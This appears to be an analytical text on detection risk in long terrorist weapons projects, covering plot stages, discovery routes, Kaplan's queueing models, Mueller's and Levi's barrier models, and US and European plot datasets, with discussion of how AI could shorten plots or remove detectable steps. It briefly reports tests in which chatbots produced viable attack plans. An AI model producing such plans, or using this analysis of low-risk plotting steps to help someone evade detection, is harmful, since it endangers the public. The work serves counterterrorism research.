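# Detection risk in long weapons projects, and whether AI reduces it

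## Why a long weapons project risks discovery

Detection risk, in the study of terrorism, is the chance that someone discovers a planned attack in time to stop it. That person may be a police officer or an intelligence analyst, but may as easily be a parent, a shop assistant or a neighbour. Most terrorists run this risk only briefly, because they choose weapons that are cheap and easy to get. *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), a report by the EU police agency Europol, found that most attacks and plots in the European Union in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods. A few plotters want a large bomb or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, which they first have to obtain, build and test. This part of the plot, the weapons project, can take months or years.

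This section examines the claim that someone is more likely to stop a weapons project the longer it lasts and the more people and purchases it needs. In *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, a study for the US National Institute of Justice, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2016) turned this claim into hypotheses to test on American cases. They expected a plot to fail more often if it involved more preparatory acts, longer planning, a larger group or a more sophisticated attack. They reasoned that the more often people repeat a preparatory act, the more likely a third party is to see it and tell the police. A bomb plot involves many such acts, because someone has to learn what goes into the bomb, acquire the parts and assemble them.

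The same team, in *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), described the parts of the claim about time and preparatory acts as conventional wisdom. The part about people is less certain. Each extra member could boast, quarrel or turn out to be an informant. But Smith and colleagues also set out an opposing argument. If a bombing takes the same number of preparatory acts however many people share them, a lone plotter has to do them all, and may attract more attention than several people who each do a few.

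A sophisticated weapon tends to need more acts, more people and more time, so simply comparing long plots with short ones cannot show which of these exposes the plotters. Smith and colleagues tested one factor at a time because nobody had studied the question before, but they suspected that the real causes were more complicated.

### The stages of a plot

A plot here means a concrete plan for an attack, whether or not the attack took place. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, divides plots into five stages in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017). Different people are well placed to notice each stage.

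| Stage | What the plotters do | Who may notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating intent | Tell others, in person or online, that they want to attack | Relatives, friends, online contacts, informants |
| Acquiring capability | Learn, recruit, and buy or steal what they need | Sellers, victims of theft, people they try to recruit |
| Practice | Train for the attack or test the weapon | Neighbours, instructors, passers-by |
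| Settling a plan | Fix the target and method, often after visiting the target | Guards and staff at the target, officers already watching the plotters |
| Carrying it out | Set off for the target with the weapon | Bystanders, intended victims, police nearby |

The weapons project falls mostly in the second and third rows. Plots have a usual sequence, but plotters do not always move down the table in order, and START notes that some choose a target before they try to acquire any capability. In the American cases that Smith and colleagues could date, recruiting came early, with half of the recorded recruiting taking place more than 225 days before the attack or its planned date. Plotters also tended to acquire expertise early, frequently through online research. They usually gathered materials late, and reconnaissance came later still, at a median of 43 days before the attack. These figures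 cover every kind of attack, including simple arson, so a CBRN project could look quite different. The order still matters for any argument about AI, because a chatbot can most easily replace the early learning, and the buying mostly comes afterwards.

START also distinguishes the stage at which the authorities discover a plot from the stage the plot eventually reaches. Police who hear of an intention to attack may let the plotters carry on, probably to gather enough evidence for a prosecution. In a sting, undercover officers sometimes hand over a harmless weapon and wait for the suspects to use it. A plot that looks long in the court record may therefore have been secret for only its first few days. The claim about long projects concerns the time before discovery. Interdiction, when the authorities end a plot before the attack, may come much later.

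### Routes to discovery

Some plots are discovered because someone close to the plotter reports them. START distinguishes tips from family from tips from the wider community. A relative may notice that the plotter has changed, while a stranger can report only what looks odd from outside. Both kinds of tip become more likely the longer a project lasts, and each added member brings more relatives and friends who might report it.

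Informants are people in or near the plotters' circle who report to the authorities. Recruiting is the obvious point of exposure, since a plotter who approaches a stranger cannot be sure whom that stranger will tell. Officers usually need a reason, such as a tip or a known contact, to start watching suspects or monitoring their communications. Once this surveillance begins, the risk to the plotters grows with every week they stay active.

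Reports of suspicious behaviour depend on particular acts, such as unusual purchases. The United States has a national programme for collecting suspicious-activity reports, and Smith and colleagues coded preparatory acts to reflect its sixteen categories. Much of what they counted is therefore behaviour that American police already ask people to report. The warning signs for CBRN weapons are more specialised. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) lists unusual buying of precursors (chemicals used to make other chemicals), movements of trained personnel, suspicious laboratory activity and attempts to obtain equipment with both civilian and military uses.

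Police also discover plots by luck, when they find evidence while investigating something else or arrest a man for an ordinary crime and learn what he was planning. START records the first case as a "separate investigation". It also has a category for intervention in the field, in which someone stops the attackers at or near the scene.

These routes often combine in a single case, so researchers simplify when they name one main route for each plot. A neighbour's call, for example, leads to surveillance, which identifies an associate, who becomes an informant. Researchers also work from public sources, which may leave out what only intelligence agencies know, as START's project page for *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* acknowledges. Still, most of the routes start with a person who saw or heard something. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) makes the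 related argument that conventional police work stops most plots, especially domestic ones, contrary to the popular picture of a clever analyst connecting scattered clues.

A detectable step is an action that another person or a monitoring system could notice and report, such as making a purchase or approaching a potential recruit. The detection hazard is the chance that a plot still undiscovered will be discovered in a given period, such as a month. Even a low hazard can add up to a high risk of discovery if a project lasts long enough. A short project with many detectable steps can be just as risky.

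### Foiled, failed and launched plots

Writers on terrorism use terms such as "foiled" inconsistently. START calls a plot foiled if the authorities, relatives or members of the public intervened, and failed if it ended because the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds. Petter Nesser, a Norwegian researcher who has long kept a chronology of jihadist plots in Europe, uses different definitions in a 2019 keynote that the University of Oslo published. He calls a plot launched once the attackers physically try to hurt the target, and foiled if it derails for any reason before that. START's division suits a question about detection better because it separates arrests from the plotters' own mistakes. Nesser's definition of a launched plot is a useful addition.

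Suppose two brothers plan to bomb a railway station. The plot is foiled if a seller reports their strange order and police arrest them. It has failed if they cannot get the bomb to work and give up, or if one of them loses his nerve. It has been launched if they carry the bomb to the station and try to set it off, even if nothing explodes. A dud at the station makes the plot both launched and failed, an overlap that START's coding allows.

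Researchers use the term "plot attrition" for the loss of plots between first planning and attack. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2023) defines it as the tendency of plots to derail because of police intervention or other factors. A long project gives the brothers more time to get caught, but also more time to make mistakes, fall out or lose interest. If long plots are unsuccessful more often than short ones, detection is therefore only one possible explanation. Smith and colleagues put foiled and failed plots together in a single "unsuccessful" category, so their comparison can test whether long projects go wrong more often, but cannot by itself show that discovery is the reason.

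### What AI could change

Chatbots and other AI systems could affect a weapons project in three separate ways, which arguments about AI and terrorism often run together.

The first is time, since the brothers might finish in three months instead of nine if they get quick answers to their questions. A shorter project lowers the risks that grow with time, which come from the worried sister, the officers already watching, and the possibility of a chance arrest. It does much less to lower the risk that a seller reports a strange order, because they still have to place the order.

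AI could also reduce the number of detectable steps. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian observe that extensive experimentation exposes a group to infiltration and surveillance. If good advice from AI prevented some failed tests, it would reduce that exposure and perhaps the number of repeat purchases. Alexe notes that people who once had to consult specialist literature or laboratory contacts can now ask a chatbot, which outsiders may find hard to observe. She adds that the physical constraints remain.

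Finally, a project might need fewer people. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to let individuals and small groups do tasks that used to take more manpower, expertise, time and money. If the brothers no longer need a chemist, they don't have to look for one and risk being reported by someone they approach. Needing fewer people also removes detectable steps, so the two effects overlap. There are arguments on both sides about whether a smaller group is really safer from discovery.

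Researchers use the word "uplift" for the improvement in a person's speed or success from using AI instead of other tools, such as web search. An experiment may find that volunteers with a chatbot finish a task sooner, but that would be little evidence of whether a real plotter would make fewer purchases or need fewer helpers, unless the experimenters measured those things too.

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), argue that AI has so far offered terrorists greater efficiency rather than new capabilities. That is reassuring about what terrorists can build, but less reassuring about detection, because plotters who do familiar things faster are exposed for a shorter time.

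A fourth possibility, which Glazzard and colleagues point out, is that using AI itself gives advance warning of an attack or leaves evidence of it. Someone who would once have read a manual alone at home may now type his intentions into a company's system, where staff or automated filters could notice them. If the company flags the conversation in the first week, the attack can still be stopped, but if detectives only find it later on a seized phone, it helps only to convict him. However, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how it is used.

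The authorities also have AI, which Byman and Subrahmanian expect will help them spot suspicious purchases and unusual travel and link separate sets of records, though both warn that such systems will also cast suspicion on innocent people. The detection hazard could therefore rise while projects get shorter, so the overall risk of discovery could rise or fall.

### Why detection may matter more than before

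The difficulty of learning how to build a complex weapon has long provided some protection, but that protection may be weakening. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, described tests in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

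Making a weapon takes much more than a plan. For biological weapons, Byman and Subrahmanian list the need for laboratories, materials, organisation, and tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice rather than reading. If instructions become available to almost anyone, prevention will depend more on these obstacles and on the risk of discovery. Some writers fear that these will not be enough. The best-known version of that fear is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future invention could make mass destruction too easy for ordinary policing to prevent.

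The remaining obstacles raise the risk of detection. Plotters who lack materials have to buy or steal them, and plotters who lack skill have to practise, and other people can notice both. An AI system that supplied only instructions would leave most of this risk in place, while one that also reduced the number of failed attempts would remove part of it.

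## Mathematical models of detection over time

Longer weapons projects usually involve more detectable steps. Mathematical models can separate the effects of time and the number of steps, and show how much reducing either would lower plotters' risk of detection, but only evidence from real plots can show which matters more.

### A constant chance of discovery

The simplest model assumes that the detection hazard never changes. Call the hazard h and the length of the project T, and cut the project into many short intervals. The plotters have to get through every interval without anyone discovering them, so the chances of getting through each one multiply together. As the intervals become shorter, the product approaches a simple formula:

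chance of escape = exp(−hT)

Here exp(−hT) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −hT. "Escape" means that nobody discovers the plot before the project ends, whether or not the weapon works.

If the hazard of detection were 0.3 a month, an invented figure, a ten-month project would have a 95% chance of being detected, a five-month project 78% and a two-month project 45%. Cutting the work from ten months to five would more than quadruple the chance of escaping detection, from 5% to 22%. With a hazard of 0.01 a month, also invented, detection would be unlikely even over ten months, and the same cut would raise the chance of escape only from 90% to 95%.

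Real hazards rise and fall, but the formula still works if hT is replaced by the sum of the monthly hazards. Suppose a project starts with six months of quiet reading at a hazard of 0.1 a month, followed by four months of buying and testing at 0.6. These invented figures again total 3, so the chance of escaping detection is still 5%. If a chatbot cuts the reading to one month, the project is half as long, but the chance of escape rises only to 8%. Halving the buying and testing would save just two months but raise the chance to 17%. Plotters in Smith and colleagues' American cases tended to follow this order, so the months that AI can most easily save may be the ones with the lowest risk of detection.

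The risk of detection also rises with the number of people involved. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used known scandals to estimate the risk of exposure and modelled how long a secret scheme could last. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gives each of N conspirators a small chance p of exposing the scheme in each period, by accident or on purpose. The hazard is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5% a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, a lone plotter has a 39% chance of exposure over ten months and a group of three has a 76% chance.

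However, Grimes's formula counts only leaks from inside. It leaves out reports from outsiders, such as a shop assistant who notices a strange order, and the extra attention that a lone plotter may attract. Grimes also had to publish a correction because he had applied the constant-hazard formula to groups whose size changed over time. For those groups, as for the plotters who read first and buy later, the hazard has to be added up period by period.

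### Kaplan's terror queue

In the constant-hazard model, the number of plots does not affect the chance of finding any one of them, but real agencies have limited staff. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) builds that limit into a model based on queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. It treats plots as customers and undercover agents or informants as the people who serve them. An attack is like a customer leaving the queue before being served. Unlike ordinary customers, plotters hide, so some agents can be free while plots remain undetected.

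Four flows make up the model:

- New plots begin at an average rate α.
- Free agents discover plots at the rate δ(f−Y)X. The agency has f agents, of whom Y are busy, so f−Y are free to search. X is the number of undetected plots, and δ is the rate at which one free agent finds any particular plot.
- The authorities end detected plots at the rate ρY. Each detected plot keeps one agent busy until its interdiction, so Y counts both the busy agents and the detected plots. The average time from detection to interdiction is 1/ρ.
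- Undetected plots turn into attacks at the rate μX. A plot that nobody interrupts takes 1/μ on average.

Kaplan assumes that the authorities stop every plot they detect and that every other plot succeeds. The model therefore leaves out plots that fail without being detected.

An undetected plot can leave the pool X in only two ways, by discovery or by attack. The detected share is therefore the flow of discoveries divided by the two flows together:

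δ(f−Y)X / (δ(f−Y)X + μX) = δ(f−Y) / (δ(f−Y) + μ)

X cancels out, so the chance of discovery depends on how the detection hazard, δ(f−Y), compares with the rate at which plots reach completion, μ. With the same invented hazard of 0.3 a month, the queue model gives lower chances of discovery than the constant-hazard formula.

| Length of project (fixed, or average in the queue) | μ per month | Discovered, if every project has the same length | Discovered, in Kaplan's queue |
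| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 months | 0.1 | 95% | 75% |
| 5 months | 0.2 | 78% | 60% |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 45% | 37.5% |

The models differ because Kaplan lets the length of plots vary. He uses an exponential distribution, in which many plots are short and a few are very long. When the average is ten months, almost a fifth of plots would need less than two months, and many of these finish before anyone notices them. The very long plots don't offset this, because a plot that would almost certainly be detected within twenty months is only slightly more likely to be detected if it lasts forty. Cutting the average from ten months to two multiplies the chance of escape by eleven if every project has the same length, but only by two and a half in Kaplan's queue model. In a later CISAC talk, *Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots* (2012), Kaplan estimated the lengths of American jihadist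 plots. They vary less than an exponential distribution implies, so a realistic answer probably lies between the two columns.

The same ratio holds in Kaplan (2015), *Socially efficient detection of terror plots*, which lets the hazards of discovery and completion change over time as long as they stay in proportion. If discovery is always three times as likely as completion, three quarters of plots are discovered, whether they take weeks or years. Plotters who make the same suspicious purchases in half the time may double both hazards, which would leave their overall chance of discovery unchanged.

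The race also explains why each additional agent raises the detection rate by less than the last, and why no number of agents brings it to 100%. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA, 2014) reports Kaplan's calculation that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate from 80% to 89%. The formula gives the same answer. A rate of 80% means the detection hazard is 4μ, and doubling it to 8μ raises the rate to 8/9, or 89%.

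### Too many plots and too many false leads

Kaplan's main example assumes 30 agents and 100 new plots a year. Each plot needs a year on average, and interdiction comes three months after detection. He made these numbers up because the real ones are secret. In the model, on average, 15 agents are busy and 40 plots are in progress undetected, and the authorities stop 60% of all plots. Changing the inputs to his equations shows what would happen if plots became faster, more numerous, or both.

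| Change to Kaplan's example | Free agents | Share of plots stopped | Attacks a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 60% | 40 |
| Plots take six months instead of a year | 18 | 48% | 52 |
| 200 new plots a year instead of 100 | 8 | 44% | 112 |
| Both changes | 12 | 37% | 126 |

Doubling the number of plots nearly triples the number of attacks, to 112. If the authorities still stopped 60% of plots, there would be 80 attacks. The other 32 happen because agents who are busy with one plot can't look for another. Agents detect fewer plots when plots move faster, but this leaves them more time to search, which partly offsets the effect. In this example, an AI system that drew in new plotters would do more harm than one that helped existing plotters work twice as fast.

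An agency can relieve the shortage by moving people from other work. The FBI did this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, raising the number of special agents working on terrorism from 1,351 to 2,398, according to Kaplan's slides on the model. But the agency first has to notice that the number of plots has grown. Kaplan simulated a sudden rise from 100 to 150 plots a year and had the agency estimate the new rate by counting attacks and detected plots. After a year, its average estimate was about 125, because many of the additional plots were still in progress and undetected.

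False leads also take up agents' time. Between July 2004 and November 2007 the FBI recorded about 108,000 potential terrorist threats, and a Justice Department audit cited by Kaplan found that the overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism. In an extended version of the model, free agents sometimes follow a fake plot until they recognise the mistake. If they pick up fake plots as fast as they clear them, the effect is the same as halving δ.

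Kaplan illustrated this with suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007, when an average of 19 bombings a year succeeded and the authorities stopped 66. He assumed that there were 50 teams of agents and informants, and that only one in ten of the supposed plots they broke up was real. On those assumptions, about 37 teams are chasing false leads at any time, 4 are working on real plots and 9 are free. In his model, removing all the false leads would raise the share of bombings stopped from 78% to about 95%. The number of teams is a guess, so the result is weak evidence about Israel. But it is a reason for caution about AI surveillance, because a system that flags more real plots could still leave more of them undetected if it produced more false alarms than investigators could handle.

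Kaplan lists four ways to reduce attacks in this model: find plots faster, end them sooner after detection, employ more agents, and delay the terrorists. He cites Israeli checkpoints in the West Bank as an example of delay. A tool that helps plotters work faster undoes the benefit of delay, even if it teaches them only what they could have learned eventually.

### Counting steps instead of months

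Some risks come with particular acts, such as placing an order, however long the project takes. If step i has a probability p_i of leading to discovery, the chance of getting through all n steps is

chance of escape = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 10% risk of detection. The plotters have a 35% chance of escaping detection, and removing three steps raises it to 48%. If one of the ten steps instead has a 60% risk, perhaps because it means approaching a stranger who may well be an informant, the chance of escape is about 15%. Removing three of the 10% steps raises it only to 21%, while removing the 60% step raises it to 39%. In these invented examples, one 60% step reduces the chance of escape almost as much as nine 10% steps, so simply counting the steps that AI makes unnecessary could be very misleading.

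A real project faces both kinds of risk, and its chance of escaping detection is the product of the two formulas. In an invented example, plotters face a background hazard of 0.1 a month for ten months, from worried relatives and chance arrests, and must also complete ten steps that each carry a 10% risk of detection. Their chance of escape is 13%. Halving the time raises it to 21%, removing three steps raises it to 18%, and doing both raises it to 29%. If the background hazard were low enough or the steps risky enough, removing three steps would help more than halving the time.

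### Barriers to a nuclear plot

The best-known use of the step model is in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), where the political scientist John Mueller argued that fear of nuclear terrorism was excessive. He listed 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion in the most likely scenario, where the group steals highly enriched uranium and builds its own bomb. If the group has an even chance of passing each barrier, which Mueller considers far too generous, its chance of passing all 20 is less than one in a million. At one chance in three per barrier, its chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

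About half of these barriers concern detection. Corrupt insiders must not talk, smugglers must resist the reward money, relatives and colleagues of the missing scientists must not raise the alarm, and people living near the workshop must not wonder about the strangers visiting it. Most of the others concern skill or luck, such as finding poorly guarded uranium or building a device that works. Mueller's odds are therefore the odds of a successful attack, not of avoiding detection alone. If ten of his barriers concern detection and the group has a 50% chance of passing each, its chance of going unnoticed is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than his headline figure.

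Several of the detection barriers, such as leaks from the team, police searches and curious neighbours, also apply for as long as the workshop operates. Mueller gives each a single probability, although that probability would be lower for a three-month job than for a year-long one. Shortening this phase would improve the group's odds at several barriers at once.

In *On Nuclear Terrorism*, Michael Levi (2009) calculates that a group with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps has less than a 40% chance overall. If better defences cut the chance at each step to 80%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. Levi concludes that weak defences can be effective together even if each looks useless alone. After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it boasted that it had to be lucky only once, while its enemies had to be lucky always. At a talk summarised in the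 Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, Levi argued that within a single nuclear plot, it is the terrorists who have to succeed at every step.

Levi also expects bad luck to stop some plots. He calls this Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism: "What can go wrong might go wrong." In 1995, plotters who wanted to blow up airliners over the Pacific started a fire while preparing explosives, and the fire led to the end of the plot. A mistake helps the authorities only if somebody notices and acts on it. Levi thinks the attacks of 11 September might have failed if officials had taken the hijackers' conspicuous behaviour at flight schools more seriously.

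Levi's more original argument is that defences work as a system, so a group that avoids one danger often increases another. For example, a group that refuses to recruit engineers for fear of informants might be unable to build the bomb. Levi imagines a group that halves its risk of failure at each of ten steps, from 10% to 5%. This would raise its chance of success from 35% to 60%. But if each precaution doubles the risk at another step, the chance stays at 35%.

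AI could more plausibly ease this trade-off than lower any single barrier. A group that could get some of an engineer's knowledge from a chatbot would give up less skill by staying small. Experiments would be needed to measure how much knowledge it could get that way. Levi's account suggests looking for new problems too, such as bad advice that nobody in the group is competent to recognise.

Levi distrusts precise numbers and prefers to study how defences interact without calculating overall odds, which makes his system hard to test. In a largely favourable review, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter complains that the recommendations are more like snapshots than developed arguments, and asks what a broad defensive framework would look like.

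### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each is calculated given that the group has already passed all the earlier steps. Mueller makes the stronger assumption that his barriers are effectively independent, so that passing one does not change the chances of passing the next. He admits some connections between them but argues that they hardly matter, because even if the true odds were a thousand times better than one in 3.5 billion, they would still be only one in 3.5 million.

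A thousandfold allowance may be too small. Suppose that 99 groups in 100 have slightly less than a 50% chance at each of the 20 barriers, while the hundredth has a 90% chance at each. The average chance at each barrier, before any group has dropped out, is still 50%. The chance that a randomly chosen group passes all 20 is about one in 800, almost entirely because of the one capable group, compared with one in a million if every group had a 50% chance at each barrier. These figures are invented, and perhaps no terrorist group is that capable, but they show that the result of multiplying many probabilities is very sensitive to differences between groups. A group's skill, money and caution affect its chances at every barrier.

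The same problem affects the constant-hazard model. Suppose half of all plotters are careless and face a hazard of 0.5 a month, while the careful half face 0.1. The average is 0.3, as in the first illustration. After ten months, 19% of the plots are still secret, compared with 5% if every plotter faced the average hazard, and nearly all of the surviving plots belong to careful plotters. The average hazard among surviving plots therefore falls over time, even though each plotter's hazard stays the same. A plot that has stayed secret for a long time may have done so because the people behind it were careful.

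Other connections make escape harder. The theft of a stock of uranium would set police searching in many countries, making every later step riskier. A supplier's report that seems too vague to act on may become convincing when a second supplier reports the same customer. Levi's trade-offs also make escape harder. Since connections between steps can raise or lower the chance of escape, assuming independence isn't necessarily cautious.

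Plotters can also repeat some steps. Mueller would enter a difficult technical task as 50% if the odds of success were even, but a group that can try three times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if nobody notices the attempts. If each attempt also carries a 10% risk of discovery, and discovery ends the project, the chance of succeeding undetected is 74%. These numbers are again invented, but they show how the risk of discovery can reduce the benefit of repeated attempts.

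Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object more broadly that engineers developed this kind of calculation for systems such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at fairly stable rates, whereas terrorists watch what the authorities do and change their plans. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations. A smuggler who hears about a radiation detector at one border crossing may choose another. The probability for a step therefore depends on the group's whole strategy, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find out.

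Mueller thinks many nuclear plots would make policing easier, because plotters would keep exposing themselves and each failure would reveal a gap that authorities could close. In Kaplan's queueing model, by contrast, more plots leave fewer agents free, so a larger share of plots succeeds. Mueller's argument seems stronger for nuclear plots, which are rare and would get the full attention of many governments. Kaplan's model fits simpler plots better, because there can be enough of them to overload an agency.

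Downes and Hobbs conclude that no one can meaningfully quantify the risk of nuclear terrorism. They note that published estimates of the annual risk differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from Mueller's one in three billion to the political scientist Graham Allison's "more likely than not". This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Mueller's figure is for a single attempt and Allison's is for a decade, but the disagreement is still enormous. The analyst Matthew Bunn also multiplied the probabilities of successive steps, and estimated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. His estimates for buying nuclear material on the black market drew on the records of just two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained any.

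Downes and Hobbs would keep such models to find exactly where analysts disagree. Conventional plots are better suited to calculation because there have been enough of them to count.

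## What records of foiled and completed attacks show

Researchers have compiled several lists of conventional plots, with enough cases to compare those that led to attacks with those that did not. The lists show how the authorities found the plots they stopped, roughly how long those plots lasted, and which weapons the plotters wanted to use. They do not directly measure the detection hazard, because nobody can count the plots that stayed secret and came to nothing.

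### How many plots the authorities stopped

START used news reports, government statements and court papers to count 121 jihadist plots against the American homeland between the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993 and 2017. Interventions foiled 82% of the plots, some only in part. Fifteen plots succeeded completely and another ten partly. The plotters' own mistakes or changes of mind played a part in 16 cases, but were the sole cause of failure in only six.

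The share of plots foiled is lower in Europe, at 58.2%. That figure comes from *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), which presents Nesser's chronology of launched and foiled plots in Western Europe, built up over nearly two decades at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Launched attacks alone show a trend towards small attacks by individuals, but terrorist networks also kept planning big attacks, which the authorities kept foiling. This supports the claim that ambitious projects are more likely to be caught, although a big attack by a network involves more people as well as more work.

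The difference between 82% and 58% does not show that American police are better at foiling plots, because START can count a launched attack as partly foiled and Nesser's definitions do not allow this. The FBI also runs many stings, which add foiled plots to the American total, and some of those plots might not have developed without the FBI's help.

Two older American lists cover every ideology. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) collected 86 foiled and completed plots from 1999 to 2009 and examined what information led, or could have led, to their discovery. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) cites that work for the figure that law enforcement thwarted about 80% of planned attacks.

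Dahl listed 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad, from 1987 to October 2010. Outsiders such as police and intelligence officers thwarted 128 of them. Another 15 were attempted but failed, the plotters called off nine, and Dahl could not establish why the remaining 24 failed. Because he left out successful attacks, his list cannot be used to calculate a success rate. As he acknowledges, it also cannot show whether informants were just as common in the plots that succeeded.

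The American lists agree partly because they share many cases, and Dahl also helped run START's study. All of them probably undercount failures, because a group that quietly gives up after months of unsuccessful experiments is much less likely to appear in court papers than one the police arrest.

### Talk and purchases

START determined the stage at which 114 of its 121 plots were discovered. The last column of the table shows the share of plots still secret at the start of each stage that were discovered during that stage.

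| Stage at which the plot came to light | Plots | Share of plots still secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating intent | 61 | 54% |
| Acquiring capability | 13 | 25% |
| Practice | 1 | 3% |
| Settling a plan | 6 | 15% |
| Carrying it out | 30 | 91% |
| Afterwards | 3 | – |

Stating an intention to attack exposed almost five times as many plots as acquiring capability did. That comparison makes acquisition look safer for plotters than it was, because plots the FBI already knew about could not be discovered again during acquisition. Of the 53 plots still secret after the first stage, 13 (about a quarter) were discovered during acquisition. The percentages are approximate because some plotters skipped stages or took them in a different order.

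Stings further reduce the number of plots discovered through purchases. Of the 61 plots discovered when someone stated an intention, the authorities let 48 continue beyond that stage and 12 reach an apparent attack. In most of those 12, undercover officers supplied the weapons, so the plotters did not need an ordinary seller who might have reported them. Almost a third of all the plots were armed assaults, which may not require any purchase that a seller would find strange.

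The stage at which a plot came to light also does not identify the clue that exposed it. Acquiring capability includes learning and recruiting as well as buying, so some of the 13 plots may have come to light because a plotter approached the wrong person. Among the foiled plots START could classify, it lists the main route to disruption as surveillance in 36%, informants in 29%, tips from the community in 14%, intervention at or near the scene in 13%, separate investigations in 4% and tips from family in 3%. But something has to prompt surveillance, and these percentages do not show what first made the authorities suspicious.

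Among 89 domestic plots that outsiders thwarted, Dahl found that informants, undercover agents or tips from the public had helped in 66, intercepted communications in 11, chance encounters with police in eight and other police work in six. A plot could count under more than one cause. Gruenewald and colleagues cite research in which investigations of routine crimes foiled nearly 20% of plots. These accidental discoveries come closest to the background hazard in the mathematical models.

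Neither START nor Dahl has a category for suspicious purchases. If a shopkeeper reports a strange order, both would probably count it as a tip from the public. Their figures therefore cannot show how many plots were discovered through purchases, which is the most important number for an argument about detectable steps.

Dahl's detailed account of a plot to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey shows how several kinds of exposure can combine. In January 2006 the plotters took a videotape of their weapons training to an electronics shop and asked for a copy on DVD. An employee saw men firing what he took to be automatic rifles, talked to his family, and reported it the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. Agents arrested the men in May 2007, after two of them tried to buy machine guns at an informant's apartment from a seller who was working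 for the FBI.

Whether AI reduces detection risk depends partly on why plotters talk. A plotter who would have asked an acquaintance for technical help might ask a chatbot instead, but technical help would not change the behaviour of one who boasts online or looks for comrades, because he wants an audience. The records do not separate these motives. If most plotters who talked wanted an audience, AI could shorten the technical work without removing the most common way plots are discovered.

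That conclusion applies to plotters like those on START's list, most of whom did not spend long building a complicated weapon before the authorities found them. People disciplined enough to finish such a project may also talk less. If so, the main chance of finding them would be through their purchases and failed tests, and the one in four plots discovered during acquisition would be a better guide than the 61 exposed by talk, although that share rests on only 13 cases.

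### Acting alone

Two thirds of START's plots involved only one person, and another 17% involved two. Only 14% of the plotters were "lone wolves" in START's strict sense, meaning that they had no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with people they took to be fellow believers. Among definite and possible lone wolves, 63% had some success. That figure is consistent with 12 successes in 19 plots, which would leave about 13 successes in the other 102 plots, or 13%.

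Most of those other plots also involved only one person, so the difference seems to depend more on contact with other people than on the number of plotters. However, START's definition of a lone wolf contributes to this result. A man who plots alone no longer counts as a lone wolf once he confides in an undercover officer he takes for a fellow believer, so the category excludes many of the solitary plotters whom the FBI caught in stings.

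The evidence on group size alone is weaker. Gruenewald and colleagues compared deadly jihadist attacks in the United States from 1990 to 2014 with unsuccessful plots. More than one person took part in about 42% of the deadly attacks and 50% of the unsuccessful plots, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures exclude the 2002 Beltway sniper killings, a long series of shootings by two men. Including them raises the figure for deadly attacks to 64%, higher than the figure for unsuccessful plots.

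None of these studies compares lone plotters with groups that wanted the same weapon. Lone attackers may succeed more often because nobody betrays them, or because they tend to choose a knife or a gun. If the choice of weapon is the reason, their record would be weak evidence of how likely one person using a chatbot is to succeed with a complex bomb plot.

### How long plots last

*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) gives the best-known estimate of how long plots last. Kaplan searched a database of 1,054 terrorism prosecutions for concrete plans to attack Americans and added cases from Strom and colleagues' list, for a total of 35 plots between September 2001 and June 2011. Of these, 28 ended in arrest and seven in an attack or attempted attack.

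Court papers rarely include the date a plot began. For 30 of the 35 plots, Kaplan found the earliest and latest dates the plot could have started, and he assumed that every day in between was equally likely. He estimated that plots last 270 days on average, with a standard error of about 40 days, and that 95% last between 33 and 750 days.

A two-phase model fitted these cases much better than the exponential distribution in Kaplan's queueing model. In the first phase, the plotters choose a target and a method. In the second, they arrange the logistics and carry out the plan. Kaplan gave both phases the same average length, 135 days each, because letting them differ hardly improved the fit. Only the second phase resembles a weapons project, and it also includes other preparations.

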